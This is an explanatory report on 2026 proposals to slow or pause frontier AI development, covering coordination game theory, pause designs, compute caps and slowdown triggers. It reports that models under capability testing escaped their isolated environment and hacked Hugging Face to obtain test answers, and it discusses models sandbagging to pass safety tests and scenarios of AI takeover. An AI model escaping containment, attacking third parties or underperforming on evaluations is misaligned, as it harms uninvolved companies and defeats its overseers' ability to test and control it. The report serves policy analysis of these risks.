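# Proposals to slow or pace advanced AI development, and how support for them inside AI companies is measured

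## What does pacing AI mean, and why is it hard to do alone?

Pacing AI means controlling how fast the most advanced AI systems improve. It can mean slowing their development, pausing it, or just having the ability to do either. The idea applies to the few frontier companies (or labs) that train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The usual examples are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. For years, most people who wanted AI to slow down were academics, campaigners and other outsiders, but since the summer of 2026 many have been employees and leaders of the frontier companies.

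A slowdown reduces the rate of frontier development without stopping it. A pause temporarily stops a defined kind of AI development, and its effect depends heavily on which kind. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model until at least January 2027. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The delay pauses one activity at one company and slows the industry as a whole only slightly, if at all.

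Much of the current concern is about automated AI research, in which AI systems design, train and test new AI systems. If those systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same, the process is called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic uses the term more strictly, for a system that can design and develop its successor with no human help, and wrote in June 2026 that this had not yet happened. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its codebase in May. People still chose most of the goals. If AI systems take over that part too, Anthropic expects the speed of progress to depend largely on available computing power rather than human effort. Safety staff and governments would then have less time to examine each generation of models before the next one arrived.

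### Now, on a condition, or later

People who favour pacing disagree about when it should start, and news reports often merge their positions.

Some people want to slow AI development now. US Senator Bernie Sanders is pushing to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. The ban would begin at once and last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could be done safely, and strong public support for it. The letter had more than 50,000 signatories, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

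Others would slow down only if a danger appeared or if rivals slowed down too. OpenAI has pledged to pause development at "critical", the top risk tier in its safety policy, until it has better controls. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal to pause in response to danger, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that labs should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Anthropic wrote in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

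A more modest request is to build the means to slow down later. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need. They did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

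That is one person's impression of a large group, and some signatories clearly want more. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his signature, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." The same request can attract people who would slow down today and people who hope never to, so the count of 1,300 signatures doesn't show how many want to slow down now. Headlines tend to present the signatories as wanting a slowdown, as in Euronews' *The people building AI are asking governments to 'decelerate' the industry* (2026).

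### The events of 2026

On 20 January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, both said they would prefer slower progress. On 4 June Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. The employees published their statement on 28 July. On 12 September Amodei published an essay in favour of pacing, and within nine hours Musk, Hassabis and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had endorsed it in general terms.

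The Hugging Face incident began during a routine OpenAI test of how capable its models were at attacking computer systems. OpenAI had weakened the models' usual refusals to see the most they could do. The models were supposed to work inside an isolated environment, but according to OpenAI (2026), they got out, reached the open internet and entered Hugging Face's systems to obtain the answers to the test. The models included the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, which OpenAI later deactivated.

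The attack understandably alarmed people who build such systems. The models had a narrow task, to score well on a test, and they attacked a real company that had no part in the exercise. Researchers call such a gap between what developers intend and what a system does misalignment. The attack also came before any release of the prototype, so safeguards added for public use could not have stopped it. Nolan reported that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

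Automated research makes this more worrying, because a system that evades its developers' controls might also be building the next system. The AI researcher David Krueger told Nolan that it would be "insane" to let a system improve itself without human control unless it was clearly aligned, meaning its goals matched what its developers intended. Altman said the security breach was the first he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training.

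The weakened refusals make it hard to infer how a model with its ordinary safeguards would have behaved, but they do not account for the failure to contain the test. It is also unclear how much the breach contributed to the employee statement. The two came a week apart, but the statement does not mention the breach, and Anthropic had raised the same concerns about automated research in June. Krueger guessed that many signatories felt a general unease with several causes, which seems more likely than that one event prompted the petition.

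### Why nobody wants to go first

At Davos, Hassabis said that a "slightly slower pace" than he was predicting might be good, to help society get the transition right, but that it would require coordination. Amodei expected AI to be better than people at everything in perhaps one to two years, and said he would prefer the five to ten years that Hassabis expected. When the moderator suggested that he could just slow down, Amodei replied, according to the World Economic Forum transcript, that he couldn't because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. He said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the remaining competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that they could work that out.

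Hassabis went a little further in a Bloomberg interview the same week. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing, he answered "I think so", but added that it would be no use unless the whole world agreed on at least some minimum standards. Robert Wright, in a newsletter quoted in the blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), pointed out that this was easy to say, since nobody expected all the other players to agree soon. Amodei was more guarded in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from the same month, than he had been on stage. He called stopping or substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable" and saw a path only to "slight moderation", in which democracies deny autocracies chips and use the resulting lead to build AI more carefully.

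Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* described the executives as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, where each party does better by acting selfishly but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* used the same term in the summer. Whether the term fits depends on how much a company gains by racing while its rival slows, as a small example with invented numbers shows.

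Suppose two companies must each choose between slowing and racing without knowing what the other will do. The table shows the payoffs to one of them, which cover everything the company cares about, including its revenue, market position and share of any harm.

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company slows** | 3 | 0 |
| **Company races** | 4 or 2.5 | 2 |

Suppose first that a company gets 4 by racing while its rival slows. It would get only 3 by slowing too. If the rival races, the company gets 2 by racing and 0 by slowing. Racing is better either way, so the company races. Its rival reasons the same way, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 3 by both slowing. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Even being certain that the rival will slow doesn't help, because the company would still do better by racing.

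Now suppose the payoff from racing alone is 2.5. If the rival races, the company should still race. But if the rival slows, the company now does better by slowing too, with a payoff of 3 instead of 2.5. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each company is willing to slow if it is sure enough that the other will. To calculate how sure it must be, let *p* be the company's estimate of the probability that its rival will slow.

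- Slowing pays 3 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, which averages 3*p*.
- Racing pays 2.5 with probability *p* and 2 otherwise, which averages 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 0.5*p*.

Slowing is better when 3*p* > 2 + 0.5*p*. Subtracting 0.5*p* from both sides leaves 2.5*p* > 2, so *p* must be greater than 0.8, which means odds of better than four to one that the rival will also slow. The threshold is high because a company loses 2 if it slows while its rival races, but only 0.5 if it races while its rival slows.

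Public evidence of support can matter a good deal here because it can change what the company expects its rival to do, and so its decision, even if the technology and payoffs stay the same. Suppose the company puts the chance of its rival slowing at 0.7. Slowing is then worth 2.1 on average and racing 2.35, so it races. If new evidence raises the estimate to 0.85, slowing is worth 2.55 and racing about 2.43, so it slows.

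The evidence has to be public because the rival is making the same calculation. Two chief executives might each privately prefer to slow down, yet both would race if neither knew the other's preference. Telling one of them in confidence does not fix this, since that executive must still wonder whether the other knows and will act on it. They need common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. A public statement with named signatories can come close to creating it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". His wording stops short of a promise to slow down. A rival learns that many employees think such mechanisms may be needed, but must still guess how much those employees can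 influence their own company.

No statement would be enough in a prisoner's dilemma. Something would have to change the payoffs, such as an agreement that lowered a company's payoff for racing alone by 1.5, from 4 to 2.5. So it matters which game the companies are in, and they may not agree about that. Anthropic wrote that the incentive to defect quietly from a pause is "enormous", because whoever carries on could inherit the lead. Automated research would strengthen that incentive if an early lead let a company improve its models even faster. But a company that expects racing to produce a system nobody can control should value winning less, because it would share in the damage. Amodei's answer at Davos makes sense if he thought trust could solve the game with Hassabis but not the one with China.

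Two companies slowing down is also not enough. If a company has three rivals, and any one of them can spoil the slowdown by continuing to race, the company needs a probability above 0.8 that all three will slow. If the rivals decide independently, each one's probability of slowing must be above about 0.93.

In another respect the example is too pessimistic, because companies do sometimes slow down alone. Besides Anthropic's delay, Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reported that OpenAI had disclosed pausing training and evaluation of its strongest model in September to work on safety, which weakened its competitive position. Anthropic had written in June that one lab could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change who was in the lead. A company can evidently survive a pause of some weeks, so a payoff of 0 for slowing alone may be too harsh for short pauses. If that payoff were 1,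 slowing would be worth 1 + 2*p* on average, and the threshold would fall from 0.8 to about 0.67.

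## What could be slowed, and for how long?

Anthropic's delay holds back one company's next model for a few months. Other proposals would restrict every frontier company, or every country, and some would last for decades. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) distinguishes three meanings of "slowing". AI progress could become slower in general, for example because funding fell. People could move from riskier kinds of AI work to other kinds. Or they could halt a category of work until they had strong reason to think it safe, which might mean never resuming it.

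Grace disagreed with people who worried about AI but thought slowing it was hopeless or extreme. She pointed out that societies often hold back valuable technologies, such as nuclear power and human cloning, out of caution. US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Such restraint is evidently common, though few of her examples involved companies racing for a prize as large as the one AI companies expect.

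To compare actual policies, it helps to ask what each one restricts, what starts it, who decides and what ends it.

| Option | What it restricts | What starts it | Who decides | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift to safety work | Share of staff and compute spent on capabilities | A company's choice or a law | Company or government | A change in the required share |
| Conditional pause | Training, internal use or release of a dangerous model | A failed safety test | Company or regulator | Evidence that the danger is under control |
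| Pause above a compute threshold | Training runs over a set size | A fixed date | Governments | Another date, or new rules |
| Cap on compute growth | New chips and data centres | A law or treaty | Governments, through permits | A decision to lift the cap |
| Slowdown of many years | Training at first, then the capability of new models | An international deal | The governments in the deal | Confidence that more capable AI would be safe |
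| Indefinite ban | Work towards superintelligence | A law or treaty | Governments | Scientific consensus on safety and public support, if they ever come |

A company can restrict itself immediately but cannot bind its rivals. A government can bind every company in its country, but only a treaty can bind companies across countries. OpenAI wrote in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that democratic processes should decide the pace of AI, not any single lab, company or interest group.

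### Less capability work, more safety work

The mildest option changes what a company does with its people and computers. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for US regulation from August 2026, describes a detailed version. It was published by AI Futures Project, a non-profit that writes forecasts and policy scenarios about advanced AI. Under the proposal, each frontier company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to run models for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable.

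On the first day, a company would have to stop most of its training runs and experiments. According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director, told a US Senate subcommittee in September that the leading labs use around half their compute for AI research and development. If nearly all of that goes to capabilities, the rule would cut capability work by about nine-tenths. Kokotajlo asked the senators for a smaller cut in AI research, from half of compute to something like 10%.

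Companies could most easily get around the rule by labeling capability research as safety research. A lot of work is both, and a regulator would know much less about it than the company. AI Futures Project would therefore make companies publish the code and results from their safety compute, so a company that used this compute to improve its products would pay for all of the work but share the benefit with its competitors. But companies would keep their best code out of the experiments, which would make the safety research less relevant to their real systems. The project suggests starting at 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies spent it all on capabilities, and raising the figure once the publishing rules work.

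Another loophole is that a friendly customer could use a company's model to generate training data and sell it back to the company. The proposal therefore bars companies from buying AI-generated data or training on what their customers do.

A related rule would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Their researchers would have to stop using the newest models the day the rule took effect. The obvious way to evade the rule would be to pass off AI research as ordinary programming, so auditors would need to see enough of a model's activity to tell the difference.

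### A pause for a model that fails a test

A conditional pause requires nothing of a company until one of its models fails the test that triggers the pause. The company would then have to stop making that model more capable and, in a strict version, stop its own staff from using it. OpenAI's pledge to pause at "critical" risk is a conditional pause, and OpenAI itself decides whether a model has reached that level.

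The easiest way around it is to pass the test dishonestly. A company could choose a lenient test, put off testing, or train its model to underperform, which is called sandbagging. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by training the model further on the tested tasks, to see whether hidden ability appears, and by having AI systems search the company's research for signs of sandbagging.

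The project's preferred long-run policy replaces the single test with a limit on risk. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work over the coming period causes an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep that chance below, for example, 1% a month. That is a high limit. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 17 months, the chance of catastrophe would be about 40% (1 − 0.99^51). The project gives 40% as an illustration of how low the US might get the risk while staying ahead of China, compared with 75% at full speed.

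A limit on risk would reward a company for making its systems safer as well as for slowing down. But it depends on the assessors' judgement. Companies would try hard to influence that judgement, and a government could use it against a company it disliked. A rule about shares of compute treats every company alike, and breaches are easier to prove.

### The compute threshold that has to keep falling

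Governments could instead pause all training runs that use more than a set amount of compute. The open letter of March 2023 called for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and the draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would have put a compute limit into international law. On the first day of a pause, a company would have to stop any run above the threshold, but it could continue smaller runs and keep selling its existing models.

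A limit on compute is attractive because inspectors can count chips and hours without judging whether a model is dangerous. But compute is only an indirect measure of capability, and the easiest way around the limit is to get more capability from each operation, which is legal.

Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year as algorithms improve. After one year, a run at the threshold produces a model that would have needed three times as much compute when the pause began, and after two years, nine times as much. So under a fixed threshold, a company can increase its effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) ninefold in two years without breaking the rule.

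To keep capability from rising, regulators would have to divide the threshold by three every year. A threshold of 9 × 10²⁶ operations would fall to 3 × 10²⁶ after one year and 10²⁶ after two. After five years it would be 1/243 of the original. By then, a rule that first applied to a few companies would also cover many smaller ones and perhaps universities, and regulators would have far more computers to inspect.

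Cheaper chips add to the problem by letting more people afford a forbidden training run, though they don't change how many operations a model needs. In an older report, the think tank CNAS estimated that better algorithms and hardware together cut the cost of training a model to a given capability about 1,000-fold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year.

Nobody knows whether algorithms would improve at the usual rate during a pause. Progress might slow because researchers could no longer run their largest experiments, or speed up because efficiency would be the main thing left to work on. Regulators would have to find out by testing the capabilities of models that companies trained below the threshold, even though the pause was supposed to avoid the need for such judgments.

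AI Futures Project proposes a cruder pause with no threshold. Companies could use their compute only to serve outside customers and would have to leave the rest idle, so all frontier training would stop on the first day. They could prepare by generating training data beforehand, and their staff could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently. The project regards this as a stopgap, partly because the US could not keep it up alone for long. It estimates that China's AI developers are 4 to 8 months behind and would take about a year to catch up if US companies stopped. The Chinese developers would also lose some speed, since they learn a good deal from American models.

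### Conditional or unconditional?

Much of the argument for conditional pauses is about timing. If a pause begins on a fixed date, safety researchers must spend it studying whatever models exist then, which may not be much like the dangerous ones. A conditional pause begins later, when there are more capable models to study. There would probably also be stronger public evidence of danger by then, so the pause might last longer. A conditional pause is also easier to agree on, because few people would defend building a system that tests have shown to be dangerous, and companies don't have to give up anything they are doing today.

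A pause triggered by test results requires tests that work and come in time. The models that broke into Hugging Face did so while OpenAI was testing how dangerous they were. Governments may also need years to negotiate a pause, and a company has to secure the model it has stopped developing, so if they start preparing only after a failed test, they may be too late. An unconditional pause avoids some of these problems because it is a simple rule, which makes it harder to game.

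How much a conditional pause differs from an unconditional one depends a lot on what regulators count as failing a test. If rudimentary attempts at deception were enough to fail a model, the two could begin at almost the same time. Governments could also combine them by enforcing a compute threshold and exempting companies that pass strict tests. A conditional pause looks better where good tests exist and someone outside the company runs them. Otherwise, a compute threshold is safer, though cruder.

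### Fewer new chips

A cap on the growth of compute would apply at an earlier stage, when a company acquires chips and data centres. On the first day, the company would have to cancel or postpone any orders beyond its permit, but it could keep training with the compute it had. It could get around the cap by hiding chips or by moving compute from customers to research. A company that uses half its compute for research could double its research compute by moving the rest, though it would lose its revenue from customers.

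*AI 2040*, AI Futures Project's scenario for delaying superintelligence by a decade, includes a loose cap of this kind. According to the review *Plan A by AI 2040*, the US and China limit growth in their robot and compute production to fourfold a year and sell permits. By 2032 the American cap is equivalent to 5 billion H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. If the total stock of chips grew fourfold a year and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, effective compute would grow twelvefold a year, so this cap would not slow AI much without separate limits on training and research.

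According to the review, the cap is likely to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. A per-person limit would reduce China's lead over the US, presumably in robots, while the US would object to a limit based on what each country already had.

### Plan A: a slowdown of about a decade

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by six authors published in July 2026, recommends Plan A but does not predict that it will happen. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without intervention, but the US and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

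In the Plan A scenario, the US proposes a deal in 2029 and China accepts. The owners of large data centres declare their chips, and every company has to stop new training runs, though it can keep selling access to existing models. Training resumes the following year under joint rules, according to Hamamoto. Companies publish almost all their research except model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Model capability is also capped, and the two governments raise the cap together and at the same rate, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario.

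By 2035 AI systems match the best human experts in every field, and governments stop raising the limit on AI capabilities. For the next five years these systems work on alignment inside heavily guarded data centres. Around 2040 regulators trust them enough to give them a growing share of control and to allow careful progress towards superintelligence.

Thomas Larsen, the lead author, said in Axios' *First look* that the whole process would take "maybe a decade or so". A much longer slowdown would probably outlast the deal. Alexander pointed to New START, a US–Russian nuclear arms treaty that Russia suspended in 2023 and that expired in 2026. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, gives a colleague's estimate that the deal has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. If that risk were constant, it would be about 6.7%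 a year, and the deal would have a 25% chance of lasting twenty years.

A country could get around Plan A by secretly training AI on undeclared chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, the project expects inspectors to find about 98.5% of existing chips and calculates that a country secretly using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. This is another reason not to let the slowdown run much longer than a decade.

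The six authors also compared Plan A with the alternatives. One of them, Eli Lifland, made the estimates in the first three columns below, and the last column gives the range across five authors. Hamamoto collected the figures from a supplement to the scenario. "Time" is how long AI takes to go from fully automating coding to being capable of taking over from humans.

| Plan | Time | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that the plan happens |
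|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China's AI projects and spend the lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through US regulation | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

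Plan A is listed at six years here because the column measures only part of the decade, and because Lifland's figures are medians that include clumsier versions of each plan. He wrote that he was "very much not confident" in the precise numbers. His colleagues' estimates of the chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan D range from 10% (Kokotajlo) to 55% (Ryan Greenblatt). The ranking of the plans is more informative than the percentages, although it comes from people who had spent most of a year writing Plan A.

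Extra time cannot account for all the differences in the table. Plans C and D differ by about a tenth of a year, yet Lifland gives Plan C a 15-point better chance of avoiding a takeover. Most of that gap must come from how the leading company uses its lead. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* compares two ten-year slowdowns. It gives a 95% chance of a great future if governments carry out Plan A well, but 50% if they simply impose harsh compute caps with no exceptions for safety research. With no slowdown, the chance is 20%. In the well-run version, capable AI systems do much of the safety research, and companies can use safer methods that need more compute. These figures are one person's guesses, but they show why the length of a proposed slowdown is a poor guide to its value.

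The strongest objection to Plan A concerns what happens if the deal fails, because the plan holds back software while data centres keep growing. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that total compute would rise about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal then collapsed, companies would resume the race with about 10,000 times as much compute. The proposed remedy is to put new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could easily seize them. Each country would then destroy its own equipment rather than lose it. This might work, but it relies on governments destroying some of their most valuable property during a crisis.

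The authors think Plan A is unlikely and the race is more likely than any other plan in the table. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz relayed one objection, that China would not accept a deal that kept it behind and the US would insist on staying ahead. He agreed that a compromise would be hard to find, but noted that other agreements had looked impossible until countries signed them.

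### An indefinite ban

A ban on superintelligence might stop nothing at first, since no company has built it. A company could also evade the ban by insisting that its next model fell short of the definition. To have any effect, a ban has to start well below superintelligence. The draft treaty in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would immediately halt all work that advances the frontier of general AI, including training and research, though people could keep using current systems. The institute thinks the halt could last decades.

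*AI 2040* calls its version of a ban Plan S, for "shut it all down", and says it might be better than Plan A. It favors Plan A mainly on the grounds that even a well-run ban would probably collapse within a decade or so, and safety researchers would by then have learned less from working with capable systems. Someone who expects the deal to last, or who doubts that more capable AI would help with safety, should prefer Plan S. The two plans can also be more alike than they sound, since the best versions of Plan S, according to a passage quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, stop development for several years while the world works out a safe way to resume.

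Better algorithms threaten a ban as much as they threaten a compute threshold. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) argues that governments could enforce a ban today because advanced AI needs scarce chips and enormous data centres, but warns that within a few years the resources needed for superintelligence could become too small to monitor. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, takes this as a reason to act quickly, but it also makes a ban harder to sustain. To address this, Plan S would also outlaw research into better algorithms, and it predicts that progress would become at least ten times slower. At one-tenth of the earlier rate, the ninefold gain that took two years would take twenty.

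## What would show that it is time to slow down?

A conditional slowdown or pause needs a trigger, a measurement or event agreed in advance that starts it. Whoever writes the trigger has to decide what to measure, how to measure it, where to set the limit and what happens if the limit is exceeded. For example, two companies might agree to measure the pace of AI progress every few months, set the limit at twice the pace of 2024, and stop training new models for three months if either exceeds it. Anthropic wrote in June that a credible pause also requires specifying what lifts it and who adjudicates.

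It is easier to settle all this early. A company already close to a limit will find reasons to think the limit was too low or the test was flawed, and some of those reasons may be good.

### The companies' own thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI both have thresholds for automated AI research in their safety policies. SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down* describes Anthropic's threshold as models that could fully substitute for its entire research staff at competitive cost, within a factor of five, which presumably means the models could cost up to five times as much as the people. The threshold also involves a dramatic speed-up in AI development, which Anthropic tests by asking whether progress has become twice as fast, probably because of automated research.

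Because AI progress compounds, doubling its rate means fitting two years of progress into one. If the compute needed for a given capability normally falls threefold a year, at double the rate it would fall ninefold, not sixfold. Anthropic would also have to work out what caused the speedup. A speedup that came from buying far more chips would not count, so someone has to estimate how fast research would have gone without AI's help.

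OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets a "critical" level for several dangers, including self-improvement. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches that level for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps that up for several months. The pace limit is much looser than Anthropic's, at five times the baseline rate rather than two, though the companies may not be using the same baseline. Waiting several months guards against reacting to a fluke, but at five times the 2024 pace, three months would allow 15 months of progress at the old rate.

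### What the companies have measured

Anthropic's June research gives some idea of how close these thresholds might be. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's new code, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

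Anthropic also tests its models directly by giving each new one some code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, so the comparison between models is more useful than the 52-fold figure.

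Claude did less well at deciding what to do next. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path and asked models to suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. In 127 other moments, when the human's next step was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time, so they are still some way from being able to replace the whole research staff.

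A large speed-up in one part of research can also produce a much smaller one overall, an effect known as Amdahl's law. If AI makes 80% of the work eight times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged, a 100-day project takes 10 + 20 = 30 days, so research is about 3.3 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 20 days. Anthropic had already run into this problem because people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it.

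OpenAI published its own figures in September, in *Research acceleration* (2026). By mid-August, AI agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had contributed less than the humans. Experiments per researcher were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, although the company's compute had also grown a lot. Agents were succeeding more often at the tasks researchers gave them, but people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expected the overall pace of progress to rise more slowly than these figures.

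The two companies' figures are hard to compare because one counts workdays of agent effort and the other lines of code. The figures don't show which company is moving faster, or whether either has doubled its pace.

Outside evidence is a little closer to what the thresholds require. The length of software tasks that AI can complete had been doubling every seven months and, by Anthropic's account, was now doubling about every four, which is 1.75 times the old rate. Doubling every three and a half months would be exactly twice the old rate, so whether progress has doubled in speed on this measure could depend on rounding. The measure also doesn't show how much of the acceleration came from automated research.

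In May, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell whether progress had sped up. Mythos was a single data point, and an unusually large increase in training compute might explain it. By September, Amodei (2026) was convinced that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of AI's growing ability to build the next generation (*We Must Pace the Frontier*). He sees internal data that outsiders do not, but a rival would have little use for a slowdown trigger that relied on a chief executive's impression.

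### How each measure could mislead

A company trying to avoid a trigger would want its measured pace to look low. The table compares four candidate measures with that incentive in mind.

| Measure | How it could mislead | How a company could keep the reading low |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | It stops rising at 100%, even if research keeps getting faster | Count code as human-written if a person edited it |
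| Length of tasks completed | Tests cover mostly well-defined software work, and the hardest tasks run out | Train the model to underperform, or delay testing it |
| Research output per person | More chips can raise it without any help from AI | Count more employees as researchers, or combine several experiments into one |
| Compute efficiency | It misses progress that comes from using more compute | Leave the best methods out of the test |

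The share of code is the easiest measure to collect but probably the worst basis for a trigger. At Anthropic it can rise by at most a quarter from its May level, however fast research becomes. Task length has a similar but, for now, less severe problem. METR found that Mythos Preview could work on tasks of at least 16 hours, near the upper end of what METR's tests could measure. METR would need longer tasks to detect a further acceleration, and those take longer to write and to check against human performance.

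Compute efficiency is the closest measure of how quickly AI is finding better ways to build AI, which is what people worried about automated research want to know. An evaluator could train small models with last year's methods and this year's, and compare how much compute each set needs to reach the same score. But some methods help only at large scale, where such experiments are very expensive. A company's best methods are also among its most valuable secrets, so this measure depends more than the others on giving outsiders deep access.

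### False alarms and missed alarms

Even an honest measurement will contain errors. Suppose the limit is twice a reference pace, and the measurement can be wrong by 20% in either direction. If a company's true pace is 1.8 times the reference, the reading could be anywhere from 1.44 to 2.16. A reading above 2 would be a false alarm, starting a slowdown although the company was within the limit. If the true pace is 2.2 times the reference, the reading could be anywhere from 1.76 to 2.64, and one below 2 would be a missed alarm.

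We can estimate how often this would happen by assuming instead that errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20% of the true pace. At a true pace of 1.8, the standard deviation is 0.36. A reading above 2 needs an error of more than 0.2, or 0.56 standard deviations, which happens about 29% of the time. The table gives the results for three possible triggers.

| Slow down if the reading exceeds | False alarm, true pace 1.8 | Missed alarm, true pace 2.2 |
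|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 50% | 18% |
| 2.0 | 29% | 32% |
| 2.4 | 5% | 68% |

A lower trigger means fewer missed alarms but more false ones. If a false alarm costs a few months of revenue and a missed alarm could mean losing control of a system, it makes sense to set the trigger below the pace people fear. But companies will tire of repeated false alarms. If monthly readings were independent and the true pace stayed at 1.8, a trigger of 2 would have about a 98% chance of going off at least once in a year.

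Requiring two high readings in a row would cut the chance of a false alarm in any given pair of months from about 50% to 8%. But a company truly moving at 2.2 would then have a 54% chance of going undetected over two months. Only better measurement would reduce both kinds of mistake. Averaging four independent readings would halve the error, which at a trigger of 2 would cut false alarms to 13% and missed alarms to 18%. Averaging would not help if all four readings shared the same flaw, for example because a company hid its best methods from every test.

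### Where OpenAI and Anthropic disagree

In December, Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were sharing data on how fast their models were improving but disagreed on how to measure this and when to slow down.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a common measure on 22 November, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). His measure is perplexity, which captures how badly a model predicts a text. A model reads the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. If the tokens that actually come next had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

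log perplexity = −(log *p*₁ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*

Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki published log perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for later models. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.5 and then to less than 2.3. He said that when OpenAI used a model with a log perplexity of about 0.76 to help with mathematical research, it began solving one open problem after another.

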